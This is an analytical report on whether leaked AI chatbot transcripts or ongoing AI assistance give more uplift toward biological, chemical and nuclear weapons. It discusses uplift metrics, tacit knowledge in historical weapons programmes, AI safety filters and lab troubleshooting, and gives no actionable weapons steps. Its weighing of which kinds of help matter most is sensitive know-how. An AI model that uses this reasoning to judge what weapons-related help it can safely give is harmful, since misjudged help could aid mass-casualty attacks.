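# Leaked AI transcripts and continued AI assistance as sources of help with weapons

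## The two kinds of AI help and how they are compared

A leaked AI transcript is a saved copy of an AI model's answers that passes from person to person, and its readers cannot ask it follow-up questions. Continued assistance is access to a model that answers new questions as the work goes on. Either can provide information useful for making a weapon, but the company that made the model controls only the second, because it can train the model to refuse questions it used to answer but cannot retrieve answers that people have already copied.

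Scientists and AI companies disagree about how much leaked transcripts matter. *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (The New York Times, April 2026) reported on more than a dozen chatbot conversations that scientists had shared with the newspaper. The companies replied that the text lacked the detail a person would need to cause harm, while one of the scientists thought even a partly inaccurate answer could have helped someone with bad intentions. Most of the evidence comes from biology.

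Baking offers a harmless example of the difference. Two people are making sourdough bread for the first time from the same printed recipe, and one of them can also phone a baker. On the second morning, neither dough has risen. The recipe's only advice is to wait until the dough doubles, so the person with only the recipe waits longer or starts again. The other describes the dough to the baker, who asks how warm the kitchen is and how old the starter is, and suggests one change. The recipe contained no mistake, but the baker added troubleshooting, which means finding out why an attempt failed and what to change.

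The laboratory version of a recipe is a protocol, a written step-by-step procedure. A protocol contains explicit knowledge, which one person can write down and another can follow. It mostly lacks tacit knowledge, the know-how that people have not written down or cannot put into words.

Like the baker, an AI model can be wrong. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) had volunteers at Los Alamos National Laboratory try a routine and harmless procedure with bacteria. While the researchers were designing the study, one version of ChatGPT kept telling volunteers to press a red button on machines that had no red button. Unlike someone reading the same instruction in a saved transcript, a volunteer in a live conversation can at least reply that there is no such button.

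AI companies usually describe the help they fear most as continued assistance. Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework sets its danger threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons at "expert-level, interactive instruction" that would let a non-expert reliably produce and deploy one. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, wrote in a September 2026 safety report that it studies help through long, multi-step tasks rather than single questions and answers. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), a brief from an industry body, has a broader list: specialised knowledge, procedural instruction and troubleshooting guidance. A transcript can contain the first two, but it contains troubleshooting only for problems that somebody has already raised.

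### Cases in between

Many real cases fall between a transcript that contains only instructions and continued help from a model. A long transcript may include follow-up questions and the model's answers, which give the reader some help with troubleshooting. But someone else asked those questions, and that person had different equipment and may never have tried the work. If the first user only asked what might go wrong, the answers are guesses about failures that nobody had yet seen.

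A collection of transcripts covers more problems than a single transcript does, and the larger it is, the more likely it is that someone has already asked the reader's question. A larger collection also contains more contradictory answers, and a beginner has little basis for choosing between them.

How much a transcript helps depends more on the reader's expertise than on the transcript's length. In tests of its Claude Mythos 5.1 model, Anthropic observed that users who knew how to challenge the model caught its errors more often, while other users carried the errors forward. The live model readily revised its plans when users objected, whereas an expert who spots the same errors in a transcript has to supply the corrections. The transcript's value to an expert depends on how much of it the expert could have written anyway.

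A reader may also take a transcript to a second model and so regain continued assistance, though perhaps of a poorer kind. It then matters whether anyone can switch the second model off. Anyone can download and run the files of an open-weight model, so its maker cannot withdraw it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) describes such releases as one-directional, because a company can open a closed model later but cannot close an open one. The paper adds that running and adapting the largest open-weight models takes a lot of computing power and technical skill, which for now concentrates the risk from them among well-resourced groups.

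When a model runs on its maker's own computers, the maker can make it refuse to answer some questions. Amazon describes two ways to do this, which are training the model itself and placing filters around it that check the questions going in and the answers coming out. Some filters redirect questions instead of refusing them. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes one that passes biology questions to a less capable model. The company loosened this filter in August 2026 because it was catching too many harmless questions, and in the company's tests the number of times it switched models fell by about 85%.

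| Source of help | Can it answer the reader's own new question? | Can the maker withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|
| Leaked transcript | No | No |
| Collection of transcripts | Only if someone has asked it before | No |
| Model on its maker's computers | Yes, unless it refuses | Yes |
| Open-weight model | Yes | No |

### Uplift as a difference and as a ratio

The usual word for the help that AI gives is uplift: the rise in a person's chance of completing a harmful task over what that person could do with other available sources. The baseline is what the same person could do without the AI help, usually with the open internet alone. If *p*₀ is the chance of success at the baseline and *p*₁ the chance with AI help, there are two common ways to state the uplift:

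- as a difference, *p*₁ − *p*₀
- as a ratio, *p*₁ / *p*₀

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) defines the effect of AI access as the difference between outcomes with and without it. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) instead uses a ratio, dividing the probability of a successful cyberattack with AI by the probability without it.

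Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI help raises a beginner's chance of success from 1% to 3%. The ratio is 3, so it is true that AI triples the chance, which sounds alarming. It is also true that the chance rises by only two percentage points and 97 out of 100 beginners still fail, which sounds reassuring. Either description can mislead. A ratio can make a negligible risk look large, since a rise from one in a million to three in a million is also a tripling. A difference can make a serious risk look negligible, because two points across 500 attempts means ten more successes, and with some weapons one success would be a catastrophe. When the baseline is high, the ratio can understate the effect of AI help. A rise from 50% to 90% less than doubles the chance, yet 40 more people in every hundred succeed.

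Tasks with many steps widen the gap between the two measures. If a beginner has a 40% chance of getting each of five steps right, independently of the others, the chance of completing all five is 0.4⁵, or about 1%. If AI help raises the chance at each step to 50%, the overall chance rises to 0.5⁵, or about 3%. The overall chance has about tripled, but almost everyone still fails. A study of one step would report an uplift of ten percentage points, while a study of the whole task would report an uplift of about two percentage points.

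In the Los Alamos pilot, one of five volunteers with only the internet finished the procedure on the first attempt, compared with three of five who also had ChatGPT. The success rate was again three times as high with AI, but this time the difference was 40 percentage points. The groups were so small that one more success in the internet group would have cut the ratio from 3 to 1.5 and halved the difference. Romero-Severson and colleagues say the study was too small for statistically significant results.

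Another weakness of the word "uplift" is that it assumes an improvement. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends the neutral term "treatment effect" because access to AI can also leave people no better off, or worse off. This matters particularly for transcripts, because a reader who trusts a confidently worded but wrong page, and cannot ask follow-up questions, may do worse than someone who spent the same week searching the internet.

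The comparison also depends on whether help is measured by what a person learns or by what they can then do. When Anthropic announced its Fable 5 model in June 2026, it explained uplift as information or advice that a malicious person could not have got from other sources, such as search engines. Romero-Severson and colleagues distinguish this gain in knowledge from what they call real uplift, a gain in what someone can do in the lab. A transcript could clearly provide knowledge, but very little practical ability.

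### Baseline, skill and difficulty

A figure for uplift means little until its author has stated three things, one of which is the baseline. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) argues that assessments should measure marginal risk, the risk that a model adds to what existing technology already allows. Companies have chosen different baselines. According to the Frontier Model Forum, in May 2025 OpenAI compared its models with the tools available in 2021, Anthropic with the online resources of 2023, and Amazon with whatever research and tools were public at the time.

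The measured uplift from a leaked transcript depends on the baseline. Once the transcript is on the open internet, its uplift over everything now public is zero by definition, however useful it may be, but its contribution still shows when compared with the internet of 2021. The Frontier Model Forum makes the general point that a moving baseline can hide a dangerous rise in what people are able to do as public resources improve, while a fixed one may become outdated. It calls the right choice an open question. For a leaked transcript, the sensible baseline is the internet without that transcript.

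In this report, a novice is a person with little or no hands-on laboratory experience, which is close to how the Los Alamos team chose its volunteers. OpenAI's threshold uses the word for anyone with a basic relevant technical background, which could include a chemistry graduate whether or not they had ever grown cells. An earlier OpenAI study, *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (January 2024), tested biology experts and students as separate groups. More skill can raise or lower the uplift from a transcript, because an expert can use more of the text than a novice can but needs less of it.

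The difficulty of the task also affects whether a study can detect uplift. A study won't show uplift if the task is so easy that people succeed without help, or so hard that everybody fails. Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded that their own procedure was too easy. Weapons differ enormously in how many steps they take and how exacting those steps are, so a result for a simple poison is weak evidence about a virus. The Frontier Model Forum also notes that better information may not be enough for someone who has no laboratory or cannot get the materials.

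Companies often leave the size of the uplift vague as well. They set their thresholds at "significant", "meaningful" or "material" help, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises "material" for having no number attached. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary from April 2025, makes a similar criticism of OpenAI's threshold for novices, which could mean enabling 0.01% of them or all of them.

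### Two claims to test

The reassuring view of leaked transcripts is that a transcript alone gives a person little uplift. On this view, later refusals keep most of their value because they cut off the continued assistance the person would have needed.

The second claim follows only if continued assistance gives substantial help and a person whom one model refuses cannot get the same help from another. The first condition can be illustrated with numbers that are again invented. If the same novice has a 1% chance of success with the internet, 1.5% with the internet and a leaked transcript, and 3% with the internet and a model that keeps answering, then continued assistance adds two percentage points and the transcript adds half a point. Refusals after the leak therefore still prevent an increase of 1.5 points, three quarters of what continued assistance would add. If the figure for continued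 assistance is 1.6% instead of 3%, the transcript still adds half a point, but the refusals prevent an increase of only a tenth of a point.

A direct test would need three groups of people attempting the same task: one with the internet, one with the internet and a saved transcript, and one with the internet and a live model. The Los Alamos pilot had only the first and third groups, as did Anthropic's trials of weapons planning on paper, where the control group was limited to basic internet resources. Such trials measure how much a live model adds to the internet, but not how much of that gain would remain if participants had a transcript of someone else's conversation instead of the model.

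The opposing view emphasizes that leaks are permanent. Accurate text helps everyone who has it for as long as copies exist, and the company cannot undo that later. A small uplift per person can therefore lead to more successes in total than a larger uplift that lasts a short time. If a transcript raises the chance of success by half a percentage point for each of 1,000 people who try something over the following decades, the expected result is five more successes. If a live model raises it by two points for each of 50 people before its maker closes the gap, the expected result is one more. The strength of this argument depends on how many people ever make a serious attempt.

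Those who hold this view can also argue that the uplift from a transcript can grow after the leak, even though the text stays the same. A novice who can do nothing with it today may train for a few years, or pass it to someone who already has the training. Readers may also gain access to better open-weight models and use them to work out what the transcript left unclear. A trial that finds almost no uplift this year has therefore measured it only at one time and for one kind of reader.

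Someone who holds this second view can still believe that refusals prevent a good deal of harm. They regard the first leak as more serious because a company can correct a model that answers too freely but can do nothing about copies of a leaked transcript. How serious the leak is then depends largely on whether the transcript is accurate, since any error that readers cannot detect will remain in the copies too.

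## What written instructions leave out

A completely accurate transcript can still leave its reader unable to do the work, because people skilled at a task know more about it than they write down. Sociologists have studied this unwritten knowledge since the 1970s, first among physicists building lasers and later in weapons programmes. Their findings are the main reason to think a leaked transcript gives little practical help, but some of the findings also cast doubt on how much help a live model can give.

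### Kinds of tacit knowledge

A longer document can supply tacit knowledge that its author simply did not write down, but not knowledge that words cannot express. Jia, Bostock, Mak and colleagues (2026) adopt a division of tacit knowledge into weak, somatic and communal types in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, an essay from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio.

Weak tacit knowledge is expert judgement that someone could put into words but usually hasn't, or has recorded somewhere hard to find. A baker may know that one brand of flour needs more water but never think to mention it. A longer recipe or an answer to a question could include this detail, if somebody realises it matters.

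When AI companies test models for tacit knowledge, they may be testing only this weak kind. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes a multiple-choice test in which an outsider could answer some questions only by knowing people in the field or tracking down a paper's authors, while other answers are known only to people who have tried the protocol. A model that does well can state obscure facts, but the test doesn't show whether someone reading its answers could do the work. The same caution applies to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which says general-purpose AI provides "some kinds of 'tacit knowledge'".

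*Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) argues that a model can study experts' decisions, describe the unspoken knowledge behind them, and so help pass it to novices. If this worked for laboratory judgement, some knowledge that now seems impossible to put into words could be written down. But the method needs a record of what experts did, and many hand movements leave no record.

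Somatic tacit knowledge is bodily skill. Olvera, in *Tacit Knowledge*, gives the example of a protocol that says to "pipette gently". A pipette is a very precise eye dropper. The right pressure depends on the liquid, the instrument and how long the sample has been standing. Experienced researchers adjust their thumb pressure by feel, and some students need more than 50 attempts to get it right. A longer text would not help much. A teacher or a model could suggest slowing down, but the learner would still have to practise.

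A skill can be easy to learn even if it cannot be put into words. Most children learn to ride a bicycle, for example, though nobody learns it from a manual. To learn a physical skill, a novice needs time, equipment and a way to tell whether an attempt went well.

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biodefence at George Mason University, describes communal tacit knowledge as knowledge that a team creates by working together and that no single member fully possesses. In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, she adds that it tends to disappear when the team breaks up. A document can record who did what, and a model could advise on how to organise the work, but the members still have to learn to work together. One person practising alone cannot acquire this knowledge, though it may not matter for a job that one person can do.

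### Copying a laser from published papers

The classic study of the gap between instructions and practice is *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974), which traced how laboratories learned to build the TEA laser, a gas laser that a Canadian defence laboratory had announced early in 1970. The laser worked at a higher gas pressure than anyone else had managed. It was neither large nor very expensive, and someone who had already built the simplest version could build another in a few days. Collins found seven British laboratories that had built the laser or were trying to, interviewed their members, and later interviewed people at the five North American laboratories from which the technique had spread.

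Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, although several had tried and the sources included unpublished internal reports. The laboratories that succeeded learned through visits, telephone calls or staff moving between laboratories. Of the twelve main transfers of information that Collins mapped, four involved someone moving to another laboratory for a long period. Visits often had to continue after the first attempt to build the laser failed.

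Secrecy was part of the problem. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that a published article was "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". Some hosts answered every question a visitor asked but volunteered nothing, so visitors missed whatever they did not know to ask about.

Even open hosts could not explain everything, because they did not know which details mattered. One laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the machining had to be very precise. Another laboratory found the machining impossible. Meanwhile, a British group filed the shapes roughly from templates and an American group used aluminium banister rail, both with complete success. Collins estimated that co-operation could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000. In another case, a group built what looked like an exact copy of a working laser, could not find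 out why it failed, and gave up.

Readers still needed to ask questions when the text gave more detail. One later article included scale drawings, photographs and manufacturers' part numbers. Researchers at an American university who set out to follow it began by telephoning the authors to check the dimensions. After the call, the researchers decided to use a different material for the electrodes.

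The telephone calls are evidence that conversation can help, since they carried useful knowledge in words alone. But the people who passed on the skill had all built a working laser themselves. Collins heard of two cases in which someone failed to learn from an informant who "had all the particulars" but had never built one. A language model is like that informant in that it has read a great deal and built nothing, but it has also learned from the writing of many people who did the work, including some who described their failures. Two failed attempts in the 1970s are too little evidence to tell whether a model is more like the informant or the people who had built lasers.

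Collins chose his case to illustrate an argument. He thought it unusually suitable because the field was new, so scientists had not learned its tacit skills during their training. He also accepted that a laboratory might one day build the laser from publications alone. The study is therefore better evidence about new and poorly understood techniques than about the routine laboratory work that universities teach.

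In *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (2001), Collins sorted the knowledge that scientists pass on through personal contact into five kinds. His list helps in judging which kinds a transcript or a model could replace.

| Kind of knowledge | Why it is missing from the page | What could supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Concealed | The author keeps it back or has no room for it | A longer and franker text |
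| Mismatched salience | The author doesn't think to mention it, and the reader doesn't think to ask | Watching each other work, or a conversation that happens to reach it |
| Ostensive | Someone has to point to it, demonstrate it or let the learner feel it | A demonstration |
| Unrecognised | The expert does it without knowing that it matters | Working side by side, or research that reveals its importance |
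| Uncognised | People can do it without knowing how, as when they speak their own language | Apprenticeship and unconscious imitation |

A live model's clearest advantage over a transcript is in dealing with mismatched salience. It can prompt the user for a detail that the user did not think worth reporting. It may also miss such a detail, because its only information about the laboratory is the user's description.

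Collins's main example in that paper was a harmless measurement of how long a sapphire crystal rings after being set vibrating. A team in Moscow had reported very long ringing times for about 20 years before anyone in the West matched them. In 1998 physicists from Glasgow spent a week in Moscow, and a Russian physicist then worked in Glasgow for a week, but they still could not reproduce the result. The Russian returned in 1999, and the group succeeded after another week of work. A member of the Glasgow team who had learned the skill later repeated the measurement at Stanford with no Russian present.

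The visits also gave the Glasgow group a reason to persist through months of failure. They had watched the visitor work and come to trust him, so they still believed the Russian result. Someone following a leaked transcript has no such reason to trust it. When an attempt fails, a novice cannot easily tell their own mistake from an error in the text, and may give up on a correct procedure or waste months on a wrong one.

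### Copying the atomic bomb

Unlike the laser builders, who had small budgets and rivals who sometimes withheld information, the Soviet atomic bomb programme had top priority and a spy inside the American project. In June 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs passed on a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the American design. The Soviet programme still took four years to copy the bomb, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to invent it. Britain also set out to copy the design, and several of its scientists had worked on the original, but it too took longer than the Americans and ended with a significantly different weapon.

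Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, social scientists at the University of Edinburgh, told this history in a newspaper article, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* (1995). Their academic paper, *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), argued that weapons design depends on knowledge held by people rather than documents, so if every designer died without training a successor, a later generation would have to reinvent the weapons to some extent, even if every document survived.

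A chapter of MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* gives two other kinds of evidence. One is the growth of the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos. In May 1942 its future director, Robert Oppenheimer, thought that three experienced physicists and perhaps as many younger ones could solve the theoretical problems. Within about three years the technical staff numbered around 3,000, partly because the laboratory had taken on purifying plutonium but mainly because practical tasks that looked simple turned out to be hard. The other is interviews with nearly fifty current and former members of weapons laboratories. The designers insisted that they still needed human judgement, even with computer programs of up to a million lines.

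Fuchs's description is in some ways the closest historical parallel to a leaked transcript. It was detailed, the Americans could not take it back, and it reached some of the best physicists in Europe. It is unclear from the four years how much it helped, because nobody knows how long the work would have taken without it. The Soviet Union also had to produce plutonium in a country devastated by war, so missing know-how explains only part of the delay.

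MacKenzie and Spinardi conceded that people in later programmes know from earlier ones how hard the task is, and can draw relevant skills from civilian nuclear power and other military work. They also could not rule out a simpler route to a crude but workable weapon. Both the Soviet and British programmes eventually succeeded, so a shortage of tacit knowledge meant that they needed more time and effort, which a small group may not be able to spare.

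### Stepnogorsk and the argument against instructions

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley makes the most developed argument of this kind about biological weapons. Her main example is the Soviet anthrax plant at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan. The Russian institute that designed the weapon sent the plant extensive protocols and samples of the agent, but the plant's staff still could not produce it. Reaching production took five years, and the staff closed the gaps in their knowledge only when a team from the institute came to work alongside them. Adapting the protocol to the plant's equipment, the staff's expertise and the local environment took three additional years of experiments, and the final weapon differed from the original.

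Ben Ouagrham-Gormley draws on this and other cases for an argument with several steps:

1. A protocol records only part of what its authors know, because it leaves out the skills they cannot put into words.
2. Every protocol reflects the place where its authors wrote it. Water, equipment, materials and local expertise differ elsewhere, so its users have to adapt it.
3. People acquire the missing knowledge by working for a long time beside someone who has it, or through their own experiments.
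4. Individuals, teams and organisations each hold knowledge that the others lack, so no single recruit can bring all of it.
5. A weapon passes through several stages of development, each with its own skills, and a failure at one stage can ruin the whole effort.
6. AI-generated instructions and troubleshooting advice are more explicit knowledge. They do not give a novice laboratory skill, and a novice cannot tell when they are wrong.

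She concludes that access to information is a poor measure of the ability to make a biological weapon. Her 2012 paper, *Barriers to Bioweapons*, had reached a similar conclusion from the American and Soviet programmes, where gathering the relevant information and expertise did not guarantee success.

The Hear This Idea podcast episode *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons* gives further examples. When the Soviet Union created another weapons facility in the 1970s, it hired leading virologists, who needed about five years to learn weapons work even with specialists training them. Former American weapons scientists told Ben Ouagrham-Gormley that they had needed about two decades. She also asked veterans of both programmes whether terrorists could make such a weapon. They first said it would be easy, but changed their minds after going through the stages. They had left out of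 their first estimate the knowledge they used without noticing.

Her argument counts against the usefulness of continued assistance as well as transcripts. If step 6 is right, the live model would not have helped a novice much either, so refusing to answer prevents little harm. Someone who cites Stepnogorsk to show that a leaked protocol is almost useless therefore can't also claim that later refusals prevent most of the harm, unless they accept her view of text but reject part of her view of conversation.

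A conversation with an AI can partly address the problem in step 2, because a user can describe the local equipment and conditions and ask what to change. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley accepts that AI may help experts diagnose problems, although they would still have to test its suggestions in the laboratory. Her objection is strongest for novices, who may not know which conditions to describe and cannot judge the reply.

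Stepnogorsk also has limits as evidence. The plant was producing a weapon for a state, and a small group might settle for something much cruder. As with the Soviet atomic bomb, the record shows how long the work took with the protocols, but not how long it would have taken without them. *Bioweapons proliferation*, a separate study of the Soviet programme and scientists from a Kazakh facility, warns that existing ideas of tacit knowledge are inadequate for assessing the spread of weapons. That warning applies to anyone who treats tacit knowledge as a single barrier that an attacker either crosses or doesn't.

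### How long the skills take to learn

Drawing on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience, Jia and colleagues at SecureBio argue that people apply the term "tacit knowledge" to everything from handling a pipette to diagnosing a failure nobody has seen before, which makes easy skills look as hard as difficult ones. They rank the skills by how long a person takes to learn them.

| Skill | Time to learn |
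|---|---|
| Manual techniques, such as pipetting and keeping work sterile | Days with supervision, weeks without |
| Carrying out a protocol in order and on time | Weeks to months |
| Recognising common failures that have documented fixes | Weeks to months |
| Adjusting a protocol to different equipment or local conditions | Months to years |
| Diagnosing failures that no document covers | Years |

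The essay also argues that the simplest path to biological misuse requires only foundational laboratory skills, which have good training materials, take weeks to learn, and often tolerate mistakes. American institutions awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, and about 7,500 students a year take part in iGEM, a synthetic biology competition. Teenagers have grown gene-edited bacteria at home. The essay accepts that a lack of expert judgement is a real barrier for novices, but denies that every dangerous project requires such judgement.

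The figures for students show that ordinary people can learn laboratory work. They are weaker evidence that someone could learn it alone and in secret, since most students have teachers, working equipment and classmates who notice mistakes. SecureBio's estimate for manual techniques suggests that learning them without a supervisor takes weeks instead of days, which is a modest delay. The lack of a teacher would matter more for adjusting protocols and diagnosing unfamiliar failures.

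The ranking fits Stepnogorsk quite well. The staff there spent three years adapting a protocol to local conditions, a skill that SecureBio also says takes months to years to learn. The two sides differ less about how hard the skills are than about whether an attacker needs them. Stepnogorsk is a poor guide to the simplest dangerous project if that project needs only the skills in the first few rows of the table, but a novice would still face the harder problem if even a simple project runs into one failure that no document covers.

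A transcript is most useful for common failures, because it can describe them and list their documented fixes. It cannot supply manual technique or inspect the reader's equipment. A model that answers questions is more helpful when a protocol needs adjusting, but the user still has to recognise that something is wrong.

### The Norwegian bomber

Brent and McKelvey (2025) reject the tacit knowledge barrier more completely. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, a paper for RAND, an American research organisation, they argue that safety assessments are falsely reassuring because they treat hands-on know-how as a requirement for biological weapons. They rely largely on the case of the Norwegian ultranationalist who bombed Oslo in 2011. He had no formal expertise in chemistry, yet he carried out complex chemical syntheses and made a working explosive.

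They also examined past efforts to write down the steps for producing contagious viruses. From both, they drew up a list of "elements of success", parts of a technical project that a person can describe in words, such as acquiring materials and carrying out procedures. They then talked with three AI models from 2024 about producing a live virus, judged the guidance accurate, and concluded that such models could already guide a motivated user. An earlier version, *Contemporary AI foundation models increase biological weapons risk* (June 2025), adds that existing tests overlook the help AI can give to people who already have skills.

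The bomber is a counterexample to the claim that only trained people can carry out difficult technical work. But one success shows only that the task was possible. Without knowing how many others tried and failed, we can't tell how likely a novice was to complete it. The conversations with AI models also don't show what a novice would do in the lab. Brent and McKelvey could judge whether the guidance was accurate, which Ben Ouagrham-Gormley says a novice cannot do.

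The case also raises a problem for anyone who relies on refusals, because the bomber succeeded in 2011 without a chatbot to answer his questions. If his success carries over to biology, it suggests that a determined person can manage with fixed sources and practice. A leaked transcript would then be more dangerous than the reassuring view implies, and withdrawing the live model would prevent less. It also suggests that some people can succeed without AI, so AI help of either kind would explain less of their success.

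### Which weapons each argument fits

Those who doubt the danger can reply that bioweapons, unlike explosives, depend on living organisms. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Apathy and hyperbole cloud the real risks of AI bioweapons* points out that organisms evolve and respond to their surroundings and to how people handle them, so their behaviour is hard to predict throughout development. In her interview, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley added that experience with one organism does not transfer well to another. Someone who switches organisms after a failure may have to start learning again. Even when each step is easy, a novice may not discover an early mistake until much later.

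The strongest counterargument is that evidence from historical programmes overstates what an attacker needs today. Those programmes were trying to build weapons for armies, and some of the knowledge they lacked has since become routine. Collins himself describes how scientists spread a skill by working together, learn which unnoticed habits matter and write them down, and eventually package a difficult experiment so that users no longer need the original skill. Revill and Jefferson (2014) likewise argue that changes in information and communications technology have partly eroded some aspects of tacit knowledge. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that novices with AI did much better on computer-based biology tasks, and suggests that the old barrier of expertise may be falling.

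A ready-made kit is designed for a particular purpose, and someone who uses it for another may have to adapt it. Olvera makes a similar point about automated laboratories, which could do much of the fine handwork but currently need experts to calibrate them for each new procedure. A reader of her essay who had worked with DNA replied that she had exaggerated how hard the handwork is, and that basic co-ordination and an understanding of the pipette are enough for most solutions. Experienced people disagree about the difficulty partly because they are thinking of different tasks.

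The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists places biological and toxin weapons on a range from a simple toxin sent by post to a genetically modified pathogen able to kill millions. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's argument applies best to weapons towards the difficult end, where a group must grow a living agent, process it in quantity and keep it effective through several stages. Atomic bombs are also at the difficult end, apart from the crude device that MacKenzie and Spinardi could not rule out. A transcript gives a novice little help with these difficult weapons, and a live model may not give much more.

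SecureBio's argument applies to biological misuse that needs only basic laboratory skills. The Norwegian case applies to conventional explosives and perhaps to other chemical work in which a person can repeat a step until it succeeds. A transcript can help with these simpler weapons, but so can manuals that existed before chatbots, so either kind of AI help adds less.

The two sides disagree most about the cases in between, such as a small group trying to produce a dangerous virus without processing it into a military weapon. Brent and McKelvey think words can guide a motivated person through the work. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thinks such a person could not adapt the instructions or recognise bad advice. Later refusals would do the most good in these cases if a reader who got stuck with a transcript could get going again by asking a model what had gone wrong.

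## What a continuing conversation adds

Someone working from a transcript gets stuck when something happens that the text does not cover. A live model can point out gaps the reader did not know about, adapt steps to the equipment at hand, diagnose a failed attempt, correct its own earlier mistakes, and suggest what to do next. A long enough transcript could replace some of this help. How much depends on how many different problems readers run into, and on whether a beginner can describe a problem well enough for a model to solve it.

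A common teaching exercise can illustrate all five. Two students want to identify a plant from its DNA. Under their protocol, they grind up a piece of leaf, extract the DNA, and put it in a machine that repeatedly heats and cools the tube to make many copies of one short stretch. They then load the result into a slab of gel, where the copied DNA appears as a bright band.

### What a live model can do

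**Filling gaps.** The students' protocol lists the enzyme that copies the DNA but doesn't mention keeping it cold, because everyone who has used the enzyme knows that. The students don't know it matters, so they don't ask. If they tell a model that they plan to leave everything on the bench over lunch, the model can point out the problem.

A longer transcript could contain the same warning, so it is a fairly good substitute, especially if the first user asked what beginners tend to get wrong. But a transcript that lists every possible warning leaves beginners to work out which ones apply to them, and it cannot check their plan. Working scientists need such checks too. *BenchBench-Protocol* (Sivakumar, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) presents 149 test questions for AI models, based on changes that scientists made to published protocols during real experiments. In the largest group, of 38 questions,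 the model mainly had to check a plan for anything missing, out of order or unsupported.

**Adapting steps.** The protocol gives the centrifuge setting as a force, but the students can set their centrifuge only in revolutions per minute. At the same speed, a rotor with twice the radius produces twice the force. A model can prompt them for the radius and do the conversion, though a transcript could simply include the formula.

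Changes that affect later steps are harder to cover in advance. If the students use a cheaper extraction kit, the DNA may come out in more liquid and with more impurities, which both affect how much of it they should add to the copying reaction. Singhal's *Can LLMs work in the wet lab?* describes scientists getting a published protocol to work through trial and error, as they adjust it to different instruments and substitute chemicals they already have. Suppose a protocol uses five pieces of equipment and each comes in four common versions. If the choices don't affect one another, a transcript needs 20 notes to cover them. If they all affect one another, it has to cover 1,024 combinations. Most protocols probably fall between these extremes, and a transcript is a good substitute for a continuing conversation only when few of the choices affect one another.

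When the students' gel shows no band, a model can help them diagnose the failure through follow-up questions. The first is whether they can see the ready-made reference sample they loaded next to their own. If they can't, the problem is probably the gel or its stain. If they can, the next question is whether the control, a tube of DNA that they already know copies well, also failed. If it did, the problem is probably the copying reaction. If it worked, the problem is probably the leaf extract.

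These questions are only a few lines long, so a transcript could easily include them. Conversation is more useful when there is an ambiguous result, such as a faint smear where the band should be, or when two things have gone wrong at once and fixing one changes nothing.

In a continuing conversation, the model can correct its own earlier errors. Suppose it told the students to dilute a solution tenfold instead of a hundredfold. When they report a strange result, the model may recheck its arithmetic and find the mistake. In a transcript, the mistake stays uncorrected unless the original user ran into it and saved the correction too. A longer transcript helps little, because the added text may contain errors of its own. A reader could catch the mistake by comparing the transcript with a manual, but only after suspecting the right line. How much this kind of help matters depends on how often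 models make such mistakes and how often they find them when a user complains.

**Planning the next step.** On the second attempt, a faint band appears. The students could repeat the copying, extract fresh DNA from a younger leaf, or send off the sample as it is. The best choice depends on what they have already tried and on how much leaf, money and time they have left. A transcript can contain a rule of thumb, but its author knew none of this.

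There is less evidence about how well models do this. Only four of Sivakumar and colleagues' questions were mainly about choosing a follow-up experiment. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes a test of a related ability that OpenAI has begun to use. The model reads about an experiment and a hypothesis, then estimates the probability that the result will support the hypothesis. The test uses 21 unpublished results from seven academics. In SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, biologists who questioned an unrestricted version of that model judged that it gave meaningful help even to experts, but that a person still had to make up for its limited judgement and perspective. Novices are less able to do that.

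### The branching argument

The main argument that a transcript cannot replace a live model is that an attempt can go wrong in more ways than one transcript can cover. A transcript records the questions one user asked, in the order that user's problems arose. Another reader may fail at a different step, or at the same step for a different reason. If a procedure has 20 steps and each can fail for five reasons, there are 100 possible causes of failure and 4,950 pairs of causes. The number of possible conversations grows even faster. Six questions in a row, each with three possible answers, can produce 729 different sequences of answers, and a saved conversation contains one of them.

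Someone would have to write down less than these numbers imply. A good troubleshooting guide lists the causes and the signs that distinguish them, as the checks on the students' blank gel did, and doesn't need to record every possible conversation. A saved conversation is usually a poor troubleshooting guide because it follows one person's problems, but some transcripts include a general list of problems and fixes.

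One objection to the branching argument is that some failures are far more likely than others. Beginners forget an ingredient, mix up two tubes or contaminate a sample much more often than they meet a problem nobody has seen before. Manuals, forums and videos already cover these common failures, and a transcript can cover them too. Sivakumar and colleagues lend the objection some support. They chose difficult questions and caution that the scores may not reflect how well models handle the routine adjustments that make up most daily laboratory work.

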